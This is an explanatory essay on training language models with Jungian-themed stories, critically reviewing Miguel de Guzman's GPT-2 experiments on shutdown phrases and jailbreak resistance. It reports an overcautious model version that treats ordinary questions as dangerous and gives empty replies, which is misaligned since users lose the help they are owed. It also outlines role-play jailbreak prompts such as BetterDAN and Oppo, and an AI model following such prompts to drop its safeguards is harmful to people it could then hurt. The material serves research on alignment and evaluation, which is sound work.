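# Depth Psychology as a Source of Training Data for Language Models, and How to Test Whether the Theory Matters

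## What depth psychology says and how text changes a model

Depth psychology is a family of theories that explain human behaviour through mental processes the person is unaware of. Sigmund Freud and Carl Gustav Jung developed the best-known of these theories in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, mostly from their work with patients. Some AI researchers now write stories based on these theories, train language models on the stories, and measure whether the models behave better.

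Suppose a researcher writes several hundred stories in which an AI discovers that it could do harm, admits this to itself and masters the impulse. The plot comes from Jung, who thought that people have to face their dark side before they can control it. After training on the stories, a model refuses more harmful requests than before. The Jungian plot may have caused the change, or any stories about a well-behaved AI might have had the same effect. If the plot caused it, developers have a reason to consult psychologists about training data; otherwise, plainer and cheaper stories will do.

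### The unconscious, the shadow and the archetypes

Freud's theory rests on repression, the process by which the mind keeps distressing wishes and memories out of consciousness. In his 1998 lecture *A century of psychoanalysis*, the philosopher of science Adolf Grünbaum describes how Freud used this one mechanism to explain neurotic symptoms, dreams and slips of the tongue. Each is a compromise between a repressed impulse and a force in the conscious self that censors it. Treatment consists of bringing the repressed material back to awareness.

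Jung, a Swiss psychiatrist, broke with Freud around 1912. He kept the idea of repressed personal material but added a layer beneath it, the collective unconscious, which all people inherit. Its contents are the archetypes. *Jungian Psychotherapy* (Satinover and Silverstein, 2017) defines an archetype as an innate core of predispositions and emotional reactions to basic situations in life, which people usually picture as the stock characters of religion, myth and literature. Examples include the hero and the trickster, who stands for paradox and concealed wisdom.

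Jung complained that readers mistook archetypes for fixed images. In statements collected in *What are Archetypes*, from the Archive for Research in Archetypal Symbolism (ARAS), he compares the archetype to the nest-building instinct in birds. In his account, people inherit a tendency to form images of a certain kind, and the images vary a great deal, keeping only a basic pattern.

The archetype that matters most for training data is the shadow, meaning the parts of a person that the conscious self rejects or does not recognise. ARAS's *Shadow As A Moral Problem* reproduces Jung's account of it from his book *Aion*, and that account is more demanding than the popular version. A person must first recognise the dark aspects of the personality "as present and real", and usually resists doing so. Much of the resistance takes the form of projection, in which people see their own unwanted trait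 in somebody else and react to it. They have to recognise the trait as their own before they can work on it. Even then, Jung wrote, people can assimilate the shadow through insight and good will only "to some extent", and some of its features are almost impossible to influence.

Shadow integration is the work of acknowledging these rejected parts and gaining control of them. Satinover and Silverstein illustrate it with two dreams that one woman had months apart. In the first, an unknown violent man chases her. In the second, she is having coffee with him, and he frightens her much less. A Jungian analyst could read the man as her own capacity for assertiveness, which she had feared and pushed away, and would look for signs that she had also become more assertive in daily life. The shadow in this example holds something she needs, so it is not simply evil.

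Recognition also does not guarantee better conduct. *Abstracts of the Collected Works of C.G. Jung*, from the International Association for Analytical Psychology (IAAP), summarises an essay in which Jung observes that modern people can recognise an unconscious tendency and still fail to act on the insight. Treatment therefore often also needs moral judgment and counsel.

Shadow integration begins a longer process that Jung called individuation. The encyclopedia entry *Jung's Definition of Individuation* describes its aim as becoming a psychological individual, a separate and indivisible whole. In the ideal order that Satinover and Silverstein set out, the patient encounters the shadow first, then the unrealised feminine side of a man or masculine side of a woman, the Great Mother, the Wise Old Man and finally the Self, which unites all of these. The therapist paces the encounters because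 a patient who identifies too closely with an archetype can fall under its influence, which Jungians call inflation.

A training story based on Jung in which an AI notices a harmful impulse, names it and behaves well ever after leaves out the resistance, the projection and the incomplete result he describes. If training on such stories improves a model, that is at best evidence for a simplified version of his theory.

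### Stage theories and therapies

Researchers who write training data from psychology also borrow from stage theories, which fall outside depth psychology and describe development as a sequence. Jean Piaget traced how children's reasoning moves from handling objects to abstract thought. Erik Erikson divided life into eight periods, each with its own conflict, beginning with trust against mistrust in infancy. Lawrence Kohlberg ranked moral reasoning from avoiding punishment up to acting on general principles. These theories do not rely on a shadow or a collective unconscious. Because they specify an order, an experimenter can test them by giving a model the same material in a different sequence. Individuation also has an order, so the distinction between stage theories and depth psychology is not entirely sharp.

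Therapeutic approaches are different again. Cognitive behavioural therapy, for example, trains people to notice and correct unhelpful patterns of thought. It gives a writer of training data a description of healthy functioning and some techniques for reaching it, but it barely addresses inherited images. Below, "framework" means whichever psychological theory a researcher used to write a dataset.

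### How text changes a model

A language model starts with pretraining. Developers feed a neural network an enormous body of text, and the network learns to predict each next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. For every token the training procedure computes a penalty:

penalty = −log p(next token | all the tokens before it)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The procedure then adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the penalty. Suppose a story contains the words "The AI saw that the order would hurt people, and it", and the next word is "refused". If the model gave "refused" a probability of 0.02, the penalty is about 3.9; at 0.20, it is about 1.6. Training on many such stories pushes the penalty down from 3.9 towards 1.6. The formula has no term for Jung's ideas or for plot, so a framework can affect the model only through the words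 that its user writes.

Several later stages can use the same procedure. Midtraining comes between general pretraining and the final stages that produce an assistant, and developers use it to train the model on more carefully selected text. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, often example conversations. Synthetic document fine-tuning uses machine-written texts that resemble ordinary documents, such as news reports, essays or short stories, instead of chats. This suits the projects discussed here because one model can write thousands of stories for another to train on.

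Pretraining text comes from countless writers, and a model can continue it in many voices. Its later training makes one voice the default. The character that a model adopts when it answers, such as a helpful assistant, is its persona. (Jung used the same word for the social mask that people wear. Here it has only the modern sense.)

Psychological themes could plausibly affect a persona. To predict what a character in a novel does next, a model has to learn patterns in how characters behave, for example that someone who admits a fault often tries to mend it, or that someone who denies his anger may later explode. Fiction, memoirs and advice columns contain many such patterns. Training on stories about an AI that reflects before it acts might therefore change more than that behaviour, because the model connects reflection with restraint in general. Since an assistant answers as an AI, stories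 about AIs bear directly on its persona.

*Research proposal*, an early argument of this kind, was an entry to a competition called the AI Alignment Awards. It holds that stories are more universal in human thought than goals are, and that AI systems should take guidance from complete narratives built on Jungian archetypes. Its author later tried a method that grew out of the proposal on the small model GPT-2. The author expected to need Jungian scholars to define archetypal data, and to have trouble finding them. One reader answered that archetypes might be too "squishy and malleable" for a safety-critical system to rely on, and that the project lacked quick sanity checks. The reader had a point, because without a working definition of archetypal data, nobody can write a comparison set that leaves the archetypes out.

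The analogy between Jung's archetypes and a model's learned patterns also fails on an important point, their origin. Jung held that the same motifs arise even where migration cannot have carried them from one people to another, and he took this as a sign that they are innate. A language model learns its heroes and tricksters entirely from texts that people wrote, so it can respond to archetypal stories without having anything like a collective unconscious.

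### Three claims that are easy to confuse

When a model behaves better after training on psychological stories, a researcher might claim any of the following, in rising order of strength:

- The training claim: the extra training changed the model's behaviour.
- The content claim: what the texts were about changed it, so the same amount of unrelated text would not have done so.
- The framework claim: the psychological theory itself changed it, so similar texts written without the theory would have done less.

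Evidence for the training claim can be mistaken for evidence for the framework claim. In a hypothetical example, a model refuses 40 out of 100 jailbreak prompts, prompts written to make a model drop its safety behaviour. A researcher fine-tunes it on 500 stories of shadow integration, and it then refuses 70. In some of these refusals, the model writes about facing its shadow. The researcher concludes that shadow integration makes models safer.

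So far the numbers are evidence only for or against the training claim, and even that requires repeated training runs, because two runs on the same data can differ by chance. The talk of shadows shows only that the model picked up the vocabulary of its training stories, as it would have picked up sailing terms from stories about sailing. To learn more, the researcher needs more arms, meaning more versions of the training data under otherwise equal conditions. Suppose the results are as follows.

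| Training data | Refusals out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 40 |
| 500 stories about a village bakery | 45 |
| 500 stories about an AI that declines harmful requests, with no inner darkness | 69 |
| 500 stories of shadow integration | 70 |

Of the 30 extra refusals, 5 would have come from training on any stories and another 24 from stories of an AI that declines. That leaves one to attribute to the Jungian framework, and a second run could easily erase that difference. This result supports the content claim but not the framework claim. If the plain AI stories had produced only 50 refusals, the Jungian version would have led by 20, and the framework claim would deserve to be taken seriously. Even then, the lead might have another cause, because shadow stories may contain more deliberation before each refusal or more emotional language, and either could increase refusals without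 the Jungian framework.

The plain AI stories are generic narrative data, meaning stories that match the framework stories in length and style but leave out the theory. Jung's views make such data hard to write, because he found archetypes in myths and fairy tales everywhere. Satinover and Silverstein match them to the characters of *Star Wars*, with Darth Vader as the shadow, because, they say, George Lucas designed the characters that way. A writer who has never read Jung may well produce a hero who overcomes a dark side. If the generic stories work as well as the Jungian ones, a committed Jungian can reply that the archetype was present in both. The experimenter has to decide beforehand which features count as Jungian, or no result will count against the theory.

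### Is depth psychology a science?

The philosopher Karl Popper had made that complaint about depth psychology in general. In *Popper's Account of Scientific Theories*, an extract from *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) describes one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A Freudian can say that the murderer suffered from repression and the rescuer had achieved sublimation, the redirection of an impulse to a higher end. A follower of Alfred Adler, a third founder of depth psychology, can say that both men felt inferior and needed to prove to themselves that they dared to act. Popper considered it a weakness that the theories fit every case, though their admirers considered it a strength. He argued that a confirmation counts only if the theory risked being refuted. Einstein's theory of gravitation met this standard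 because it predicted a shift in the apparent positions of stars near the sun, which the observations of 1919 could have contradicted.

Grünbaum was also critical of Freud's theory, but he thought that evidence could contradict it. For instance, Freud held that people tend to forget what distresses them, but conceded that distressing memories are often the hardest to forget. Grünbaum counts this against the theory of repression, which he could not do if the theory were untestable. His objection is to the evidence offered for the theory. Grünbaum (1986), in *Précis of The Foundations of Psychoanalysis*, argues that what patients report in treatment tends to reflect the analyst's expectations, and that successful treatment may be a placebo effect. He wanted the theory tested in well-designed studies outside the consulting room.

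Jung's theory of archetypes is no better supported. According to Satinover and Silverstein, the many case studies describing archetypal imagery cannot provide compelling support for the theory because they consist of patients' reports and therapists' interpretations, and the patients often become followers. Satinover and Silverstein see more research support for Jung's typology of introverts and extraverts, but that is not the part of his work being used to train models.

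Depth psychology has its defenders. *The "Tally Argument" and the Validation of Psychoanalysis* (1990) responds to an old objection that is close to the problem with the invented experiment: psychoanalysis may help patients for reasons unconnected with repression or insight, in which case its successes are no evidence for Freud's theory. Grünbaum had argued that Freud could escape this objection only by holding that no other treatment works, which is false. The paper replies that Freud never made so extreme a claim. That may rescue Freud's logic, but it does not show that insight cures people. Solms (2018), in *The Neurobiological Underpinnings of Psychoanalytic Theory and Therapy*, offers a more constructive defence by seeking a basis in brain science for three core claims, about innate emotional needs, learning from experience and unconscious mental processing. These claims are broad, and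 the last needs care. The unconscious processing that cognitive psychologists study, such as the rapid search for a forgotten name, does not support the existence of archetypes, and Grünbaum had already pointed out that it does not support a store of repressed wishes either.

The dispute matters less for training data, though, because a theory can be false of humans and still yield useful text. A novelist who believes in astrology may use it to create twelve distinct and consistent characters, and a model trained on the novels would learn from those characters even if astrology is false. Similarly, Jung's account of the shadow might help writers reliably produce scenes in which an AI thinks honestly about a temptation before it acts. A theory could also be true of people but useless for models, which have no childhood and may have nothing that resembles repression.

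For the same reason, a successful experiment would not show that Jung was right. Critics have long accused Jungian therapists of indoctrinating their patients, and classical Jungians answer that the sequence of archetypes emerges from within the patient without being taught. A fine-tuning experiment can't support that answer, because the researcher teaches the model the sequence through the training stories.

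## Training GPT-2 on Jungian stories

Miguel de Guzman published the *Research proposal* for Jungian training data in March 2023. He had worked for 14 years as an accountant in the construction industry, and he ran his AI experiments on his own computer. When a reader asked for quick sanity checks, de Guzman replied that testing would come once the project was approved. He did not wait for approval, though, and by late April he had trained a model and posted results. By February 2024 he had a version that, by his count, withstood two thirds of his jailbreak attempts.

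Nearly all of this work used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. De Guzman started with the medium size and then used GPT-2 XL, the largest, which has about 1.5 billion weights. Both were small and old by 2023, when millions of people were already using ChatGPT. GPT-2 never went through the further training that turns a model into an assistant, so it has no default persona. If someone asks whether it will kill humans, it may well continue with a villain's speech, because the question resembles a line from a thriller.

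### The shutdown phrase

De Guzman called his first method Archetypal Transfer Learning. He repeatedly gave an OpenAI model the same instruction to write an inspiring story about an AI named Guardian that helps people, promises to shut itself down if it becomes too clever for them, and says "activate Oath" when it does. He fine-tuned GPT-2 medium on the resulting 549 stories, then prompted it 1,000 times and counted 386 shutdowns.

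The first result of the Jungian proposal came from a dataset that kept the word "archetype" but little else of Jung's theory. De Guzman gave Guardian five archetypes of his own: rationality, solution-seeking, alliance with humans, compassionate superintelligence and self-sacrifice. He explained in a footnote that traditional Jungian patterns would not work for getting an AI to shut itself down willingly.

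*The Multidisciplinary Approach to Alignment (MATA) and Archetypal Transfer Learning (ATL)*, the next account of the method, from June 2023, lists Jungian archetypes as one of ten sources of "robust concepts", along with physics, economics and stoicism. De Guzman chose the ten because he had seen them work in business and accounting. He had moved to GPT-2 XL and written a longer story prompt, which mentioned the shutdown phrase five times so that the stories would repeat it. The model produced a shutdown in 29.33% of its replies when asked what it would do if its knowledge of an incurable virus could harm people. The rate rose to 50.67% when he addressed the model as Guardian.

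De Guzman also wanted to avoid the biases of the human raters whose judgments shape most AI assistants. But he used stories from ChatGPT, which was itself trained using such ratings.

The best-known figure, 57.33%, comes from *Exploring Functional Decision Theory (FDT) and a modified version (ModFDT)*, which he posted in July 2023. For this test, he fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on 472 new stories and gave it three prompts, 75 times each. Each prompt announced the result of an AI experiment.

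| Event announced in the prompt | Shutdowns out of 75 | "False triggers" | Other replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unforeseen, powerful AI emerges | 43 (57.33%) | 23 | 9 |
| Industrial robots malfunction | 23 (30.67%) | 29 | 23 |
| A deadly, incurable virus appears | 32 (42.67%) | 22 | 21 |

The headline number is the best of the three, and the average is about 44%. Successive edits of *Archetypal Transfer Learning*, a summary page on the Alignment Forum, changed the reported rate from 38.6% to 29.33%, then to 50.67% and finally to 57.33%. The model, the prompt and the stories also changed, so these rates don't show whether the method improved.

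A more basic problem is how de Guzman counted shutdowns. In *Simulating Shutdown Code Activations in an AI Virus Lab*, he counts any reply that contains "activate oath" as a shutdown. Two of the sample replies meet this rule even though one goes on to describe a chain reaction that will wipe out all life on Earth, and in the other the AI pauses and waits for a human to give the command. The July test at least sets aside a third of all replies as false triggers, but it doesn't define the term.

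GPT-2 cannot turn itself off, and de Guzman did not connect the phrase "activate oath" to any shutdown mechanism. The model was writing stories in which an AI shuts down. He prints one of the 472 training stories in full. It contains the phrase nine times, and one of its crises is a viral outbreak, much like the virus prompt in the test. After training on hundreds of such stories, a model assigns a high probability to "oath" after "activate", and to the whole phrase in a passage about an AI in a crisis.

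The rate therefore measures how strongly a prompt elicits the training stories. De Guzman presented it as evidence that the model is corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it. Testing corrigibility would require a situation in which the model could actually resist or comply, preferably one unlike the stories.

The July test shows that the training was selective. De Guzman asked the model 675 ordinary questions, on subjects such as dogs, relativity and the *Mona Lisa*, and the phrase appeared in only two replies, both to "What is love?" The model had learned to use the phrase in a particular type of situation. The stories had a real effect, but it supports at most the content claim, that what the texts were about made the difference.

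The theory used to explain the results also kept changing. The July post presents the experiment as an implementation of functional decision theory, a philosophical account of how an agent should choose when others can predict its choice. In an addendum, de Guzman concedes that his simulations did not fit that theory. Within four months, he had used much the same kind of story to illustrate archetypes, robust concepts and a decision theory. The shutdown rates would have been the same under any of these labels. A commenter on the post made the related point that getting a model to predict words people prefer does not make it aligned.

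### The turn to the shadow

A failed prediction brought Jung back to the centre of the project. De Guzman had expected larger models to produce the shutdown phrase more often. In *Relevance of Harmful Intelligence Data in Training Datasets*, from October 2023, he compared GPT-2 XL with GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion weights, using the same stories and settings for both. Across four crisis prompts, GPT-2 XL now produced the phrase in 62.67% to 97.33% of its replies, while the larger GPT-Neo produced it in only 20% to 25.33%.

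De Guzman looked for the reason in the models' original training text. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users linked to and approved of, while GPT-Neo was trained on a public collection called the Pile. He guessed that the Reddit pages contained more discussion of dangerous AI, so GPT-2 XL had already seen more relevant text when he used the stories to train it to recognise danger in itself. He admitted that he had not examined the Pile closely. A simpler possible explanation is that his settings, which he had spent months adjusting to GPT-2, suited GPT-Neo badly.

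He concluded from this that a model has to know about harm to avoid it, an idea that others have since tested without drawing on Jung. He had earlier thought it unwise to put harmful material into training data, but he now wrote that integrating the shadow into AI systems was "of paramount importance" and named Jung as the thinker who had explored the subject most deeply.

The next stories were about the shadow. The *Model Card for GPT-2XL "Individuated"*, which describes one intermediate model, says that de Guzman trained the model on stories about the shadow, the anima and the animus (Jung's names for the feminine side of a man and the masculine side of a woman). The card promises better ethical decisions and mentions a rigorous evaluation but gives no results.

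### Ten datasets, one after another

De Guzman named his second method Reinforcement Learning using Layered Morphology, or RLLM. In linguistics, morphology is the study of how words are formed. He uses the term more loosely, for any pattern of language that a dataset repeats with variations. His example is five sentences that each describe a dog with five adjectives. A model trained on them should learn to describe dogs this way without memorising any one sentence. Each RLLM dataset repeats one such pattern, usually several hundred times, and the layers are the datasets applied in order.

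Version 1 used 24 datasets and took more than 1,000 hours of training. It worked too well, and the model treated every question as a possible danger. When asked about photosynthesis, it warned that the catalyst must not pose risks to users or society. For version 2, as de Guzman recalls in *RLLMv7 Shadow Integration Theory Tests and Results*, he used three datasets to turn GPT-2 XL and two other small models into paperclip maximisers, named after a well-known thought experiment about an AI whose goal is to turn everything into paperclips. He found the result "both amusing and unsettling". It also shows that the layered procedure doesn't itself favour good behaviour, so any good it does has to come from the texts.

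Version 3, the one with the jailbreak results, is the subject of *GPT2XL_RLLMv3 vs. BetterDAN, AI Machiavelli & Oppo Jailbreaks* (2024). De Guzman writes the training as a formula:

Y_compressed = C10(C9(…C2(C1(Y, X1), X2)…, X9), X10)

Y is the original GPT-2 XL and X1 to X10 are the datasets. Each C is a round of training. The formula reads from the inside out. C1 takes the original model and trains it on X1, which gives a slightly changed model. C2 takes that changed model and trains it on X2, and so on, until C10 produces the finished version. In shorter notation, with Y0 as the original model:

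Yi = Ci(Yi−1, Xi), for i = 1 to 10

Each round starts from the weights the previous round produced, so the order of the datasets can matter. A later dataset can build on what the model learned from an earlier one or partly erase it.

Each round, which he calls a compression (C), is ordinary fine-tuning. He took the word from a talk by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, on the connection between prediction and compression. The two are connected because, if a model gives the next token a probability p, a computer can use the model to store that token in about −log2 p bits. Raising the probability of "refused" from 0.02 to 0.20 reduces the storage needed from 5.6 bits to 2.3. This number of bits is the usual training penalty in different units, and nearly every language model learns by reducing it.

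The ten datasets contain the following.

| Dataset | Form | Content |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | Stories | An AI becomes malevolent |
| X2 | Stories | The same AI gains control of its dark intentions and uses them for good |
| X3 | Stories | A malfunctioning AI turns to Jungian psychology and physics and learns that chaos can open up opportunities |
| X4 | Stories | An AI facing an ethical dilemma integrates the feminine aspects of its training data |
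| X5 | Stories | An AI facing an ethical dilemma integrates the masculine aspects |
| X6 and X7 | Stories | Individuation: an AI accepts its shadow, its chaos and its feminine and masculine sides, and puts them in the service of good |
| X8 | Questions and answers | An assistant named "Aligned AI" answers ethically and transparently |
| X9 | Questions and answers | Aligned AI answers more varied questions, at greater length |
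| X10 | Questions and answers | Aligned AI refuses weird, wrong or ambiguous questions |

X1 covers the shadow and X2 covers its integration. De Guzman says Jung's account of the shadow motivated X1, X2, X3 and X6. The stories also roughly follow Jung's order, from the shadow to the feminine and masculine sides and then to a united whole. But they skip the Great Mother and the Wise Old Man, and they give the AI both a feminine and a masculine side, whereas Jung gave a person one or the other. De Guzman describes X6 and X7 in almost the same words, so it is unclear what X7 adds.

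X8 to X10 contain no stories, and nothing in their descriptions is Jungian. They are examples of an assistant answering politely or declining, much like the material any developer would use to turn a text predictor into a chatbot.

De Guzman trained on each dataset for one pass, updating the weights after every 32 pieces. His list of settings gives three conflicting values for weight decay, which keeps the weights from growing too large. One entry mentions a "first 23 runs", apparently left over from version 1, which had 24 datasets. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to check his published code to see which value he used.

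### Why it is not reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, the answer gets a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the usual variant for chatbots, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and a second model learns to predict their preferences.

RLLM instead trains GPT-2 XL to predict texts that were written beforehand. The model produces no answers of its own during training and receives no scores. In a later restatement, *Unlocking Ethical AI and Improving Jailbreak Defenses*, de Guzman describes each stage as fine-tuning the current model on a new dataset, without human feedback or labels for individual responses. Sequential fine-tuning would be an accurate name for the method.

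De Guzman wanted to avoid human feedback because organisations can slip their biases into it. He still decided which stories the model would read, what counted as a good ending and the order of the lessons, so his own judgment influenced the model through the training data.

### What version 3 did under attack

The attacks were three role-play prompts of a kind that circulated widely at the time. Each asks the model to act as an AI without rules, then asks whether it will kill humans. De Guzman reports that all three worked on the original GPT-2 XL, and he shows at least one working on much stronger models, including ChatGPT 3.5 and Llama-2-70B. He then ran each prompt 500 times on version 3, with some randomness in the replies. The defence rate is the share of replies he judged acceptable.

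Version 3 defended against 344 of 500 attempts with the first prompt (68.8%), 335 of 500 with the second (67%) and 338 of 500 with the third (67.6%). In total, it defended against 1,017 of 1,500 attempts (67.8%).

The total covers only three prompts and one question, so the test is narrow. With 500 samples per prompt, sampling chance alone can move a rate by about four percentage points either way, so the three results are effectively equal. More samples would make each rate more precise but would not show how the model responds to other prompts.

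The result depended heavily on the question. When De Guzman kept the third role-play prompt but replaced the question about killing with a request to say something offensive, the defence rate fell to 33.4%. Shortening or lengthening the question about killing also weakened the defence. When he asked about killing humans without any role-play, version 3 answered acceptably 96.6% of the time, according to figures he gave later in *RLLMv7 Shadow Integration Theory Tests and Results*.

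All three prompts also mention Aligned AI, the name of the assistant in X8 to X10. The prompts meant to break the model therefore contained a cue to the polite character it had just been trained to play. The cue did not protect the model from the reworded attack, but it may have raised all the rates.

That character was strong even in the model's replies to ordinary questions. When asked whether it would drink water, version 3 began by offering to discuss the ethical considerations of drinking water. When asked to discuss the effects of income inequality and propose solutions, with randomness set close to zero, it only thanked the user for the question and said it was glad to be of service. A reply like that would count as a successful defence against any jailbreak, so a defence rate can't distinguish a model that recognises harmful requests from one that gives little substance in any reply.

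Other tests are more encouraging. De Guzman put 35 demanding questions to the original model and to version 3, 20 times each, and judged version 3 more coherent and more polite. It also finished 2.86 times faster, most likely because its answers were shorter. *RLLMv10 experiment* reports results on a puzzle about a transparent bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". In 72 of 100 attempts, version 3 correctly answered that a person looking at the bag believes it holds popcorn, compared with 55 of 200 for the original model. Nothing in the descriptions of the ten datasets resembles this puzzle, so the training may have improved more than politeness, although one puzzle is thin evidence. De Guzman also started a standard test of general knowledge but stopped because it would have taken an estimated 58 days on his laptop.

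### De Guzman's case and Gwern's objections

De Guzman argues for the method because he expects at least one person in a hundred to attack any AI system they can reach. A model trained only on harmless text, which he compares to a rabbit, would have no defence against them. He applies shadow integration to machines by arguing that a model that has learned what malice looks like and how to control it should be able to recognise an attack. He adds that none of his datasets contained jailbreaks, so the resistance must have come from something more general.

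That last point is the strongest part of his case, but X10 weakens it. Although the dataset contains no jailbreaks, it consists of refusals of weird, wrong or ambiguous questions, and a long prompt asking an assistant to impersonate a lawless AI clearly counts as weird.

"I do not know why it made GPT2XL resilient to jailbreak attacks," de Guzman wrote, and he invited readers to suggest reasons. *Unlocking Ethical AI and Improving Jailbreak Defenses* offers three possible explanations: the layers may support one another, the sequence may imitate human moral development, or training all the weights may leave no back door for an attacker. When a commenter called that post "way overhyped", de Guzman agreed that it was full of hype and said he was not certain that the method worked. He added that the same process had produced a GPT-2 XL that feared ice cream and another that behaved like a minor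 god. He meant this as a sign of the method's power, but it equally suggests that sequential fine-tuning can install almost any character, whether or not that character has a Jungian shadow.

The most probing criticism came from Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, in the comments under the version 3 post. Gwern first argued that a jailbreak doesn't strip away a modern chatbot's assistant training, because the jailbroken model doesn't go back to continuing random web text. GPT-4 tended to rhyme even when users asked for a poem without rhymes, and in Gwern's tests it still did so after a jailbreak. Gwern concluded that the assistant persona was still there but had switched from obnoxiously helpful to obnoxiously harmful, a change AI researchers call the Waluigi effect, after the villainous double of the Nintendo character Luigi. Gwern suspected that a very small number of the model's weights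 controlled the switch.

De Guzman disagreed. He thought misalignment, like ethical values, was spread over the whole network because every input passes through all the layers. In his post he had warned that if even 2% of the weights were left unaligned, they might corrupt the rest. RLLM trains all the weights, so he thought it left none unaligned, which would explain the 67.8%.

Gwern answered that this does not follow. The whole network influences the output, but the relevant difference might still lie in a small, simple feature inside it. Changing all the weights also changes that feature, wherever it is. Gwern compared this to erasing a person's memory of their grandmother. If one brain cell held the memory, a surgeon could erase it by removing that cell. A blow to the head could also erase it, but that would not show where the memory was stored. Gwern also warned against drawing conclusions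 from GPT-2, since OpenAI had built GPT-3 partly because GPT-2 was not smart enough for training with human feedback to work well.

De Guzman replied that a personality, unlike a single memory, may well involve the entire network. He thought Gwern was underrating GPT-2 XL and overlooking the evidence from De Guzman's own projects, but promised to keep the warning in mind.

Gwern's logic was right, and it applies to more than the two of them discussed. De Guzman changed all the weights at once, so he could not tell which mattered. He also applied ten datasets and tested the final model, so he could not tell which datasets mattered either. Jung's concept of the shadow could therefore account for all of his success or none of it.

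### The missing comparisons

The version 3 post compares the original GPT-2 XL with the same model after all ten rounds. That supports the training claim, that the extra training changed the model's behaviour, at least for the prompts he used. *The Core Claim*, a page on de Guzman's own site, now goes further and calls the effect "entirely attributable to training methodology". To find out what in the training was responsible, he would have needed at least these arms, and he ran none of them:

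- Training without the shadow stories. If the defence rate stayed near 68% without X1 and X2, and without the parts of X3, X6 and X7 that repeat their theme, the shadow would be unnecessary.
- Neutral stories in place of the Jungian ones. Seven sets of stories on unrelated subjects, equally long, would show how much comes from extra training on tidy machine-written prose.
- The question-and-answer sets alone. This arm needs only three rounds of training, and it tests the most obvious rival explanation.

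The published evidence seems to favor the rival explanation, that the question-and-answer sets (X8 to X10) mattered more than the stories, though the stories may have made those sets more effective. X8 to X10 came last, so no later training could overwrite their effects. They taught the model its new name and gave it practice in refusing. Its replies typically open with "As Aligned AI" and close by thanking the user, so they read more like an assistant answering questions than an AI in a story confronting its dark side.

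De Guzman alone decided which replies counted as defended, knowing which model had written them, and the post gives no written criteria for borderline cases. He read more than 3,000 replies, many of them vile enough to make him vomit, which would make it hard to apply a standard evenly. A second reader could have checked a sample without knowing which model had written each reply. He also reports only one training run of version 3, so we don't know how much the rate would vary if he repeated the training on the same data.

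Some of these gaps exist because training was slow. At the pace of version 1, ten rounds would have taken about 18 days, and every full comparison would have taken as long again. A rented graphics processor can now do the same work in hours. De Guzman also published the model as it stood after each of the ten rounds, in the collection that includes *RLLMv3.2 10*, so anyone can do a first check without any more training. They can run the three role-play prompts on the model after X7, when it had been trained only on stories, and again after X8, X9 and X10.

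De Guzman studied the shadow stories themselves. He kept them in both versions, moving them later in the sequence for version 7 and adding more for version 10.

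## Two follow-up tests of the Jungian explanation

De Guzman suspected that two of the ten datasets had made version 3 resistant to jailbreaks: X1, in which an AI turns evil, and X2, in which it learns to control its evil side. To test this, he trained GPT-2 XL on the same ten datasets again, but with those two later in the sequence. He reported the test in late February 2024, less than three weeks after publishing the version 3 results. In March he tried adding more stories to X1.

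### Version 7: the same stories in a different order

De Guzman published the files for each stage under the account name migueldeguzmandev, and they show the new order. Training began with the stories about chaos (*GPT2XL_RLLMv7-1*), then the stories about the feminine side (*GPT2XL_RLLMv7-2*). The shadow stories came fourth (*GPT2XL_RLLMv7-4*) and the shadow-integration stories fifth (*GPT2XL_RLLMv7-5*). By elimination, the stories about the masculine side came third.

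| Position | Version 3 | Version 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shadow (X1) | Chaos (X3) |
| 2 | Shadow integration (X2) | Feminine side (X4) |
| 3 | Chaos (X3) | Masculine side (X5) |
| 4 | Feminine side (X4) | Shadow (X1) |
| 5 | Masculine side (X5) | Shadow integration (X2) |
| 6 to 10 | Individuation, then questions and answers | The same |

He expected version 7 to resist attacks better than version 3 because the shadow material was now closer to the end of training, which he thought would give it more influence on the finished model. Jung's order would have suggested the opposite, since a patient is supposed to meet the shadow first.

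De Guzman then repeated two of the attacks he had used on version 3. The BetterDAN prompt tells the model to answer every question twice, once normally and once as a character with no restrictions, and asks whether it will kill humans. The reworded Oppo prompt tells the model to play an AI that always says the opposite of Aligned AI, asks for something offensive, and supplies the opening words of the reply for the model to continue.

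| Test | Version 3 defended | Version 7 defended |
|---|---|---|
| "Will you kill humans?" without role-play | 96.6% | 97.5% (195 of 200) |
| BetterDAN | 68.8% (344 of 500) | 52% (104 of 200) |
| Reworded Oppo | 33.4% | 14.5% (29 of 200) |

Without role-play, the two models did equally well. Under attack, version 7 did 16.8 points worse on one prompt and 18.9 points worse on the other. De Guzman wrote that this result contradicted his hypothesis, and concluded that the shadow stories probably work better early in training.

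### Why the difference appeared only under attack

De Guzman also asked both models the 35 demanding questions from his version 3 tests. He found the replies almost identical except on string theory, where version 7 warned that the theory is unproven and version 3 only thanked the user. His printout contains at least one more difference, in the opposite direction. When asked about quantum mechanics, version 3 attempted a short explanation and version 7 declined to give a full one.

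The models looked so alike partly because of how he tested them. For these questions he set the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token, almost to zero. A model gives every possible next token a score x and turns the scores into probabilities with this formula, in which T is the temperature:

p(token i) = exp(xᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ/T)

De Guzman could not set T to exactly zero because the formula divides by it, so he used 0.000000000000001. At that setting, the highest-scoring token gets practically all the probability, so the model gives the same reply every time. He ran the BetterDAN attack at 0.7, where the model often picks lower-scoring tokens.

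Suppose a reply depends on a single word. In version 3, the acceptable word scores 2 and the harmful word scores 1. In version 7, the acceptable word still scores 2, but the harmful word scores 1.8. Near zero temperature, both models always choose the acceptable word. At a temperature of 0.7, version 3 chooses it about 81% of the time and version 7 about 57%. A modest shift in the scores can therefore have a large effect at 0.7 that a test near zero would miss.

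The plain question about killing was not very informative either, because version 3 already answered it acceptably almost every time, leaving hardly any room for version 7 to do better.

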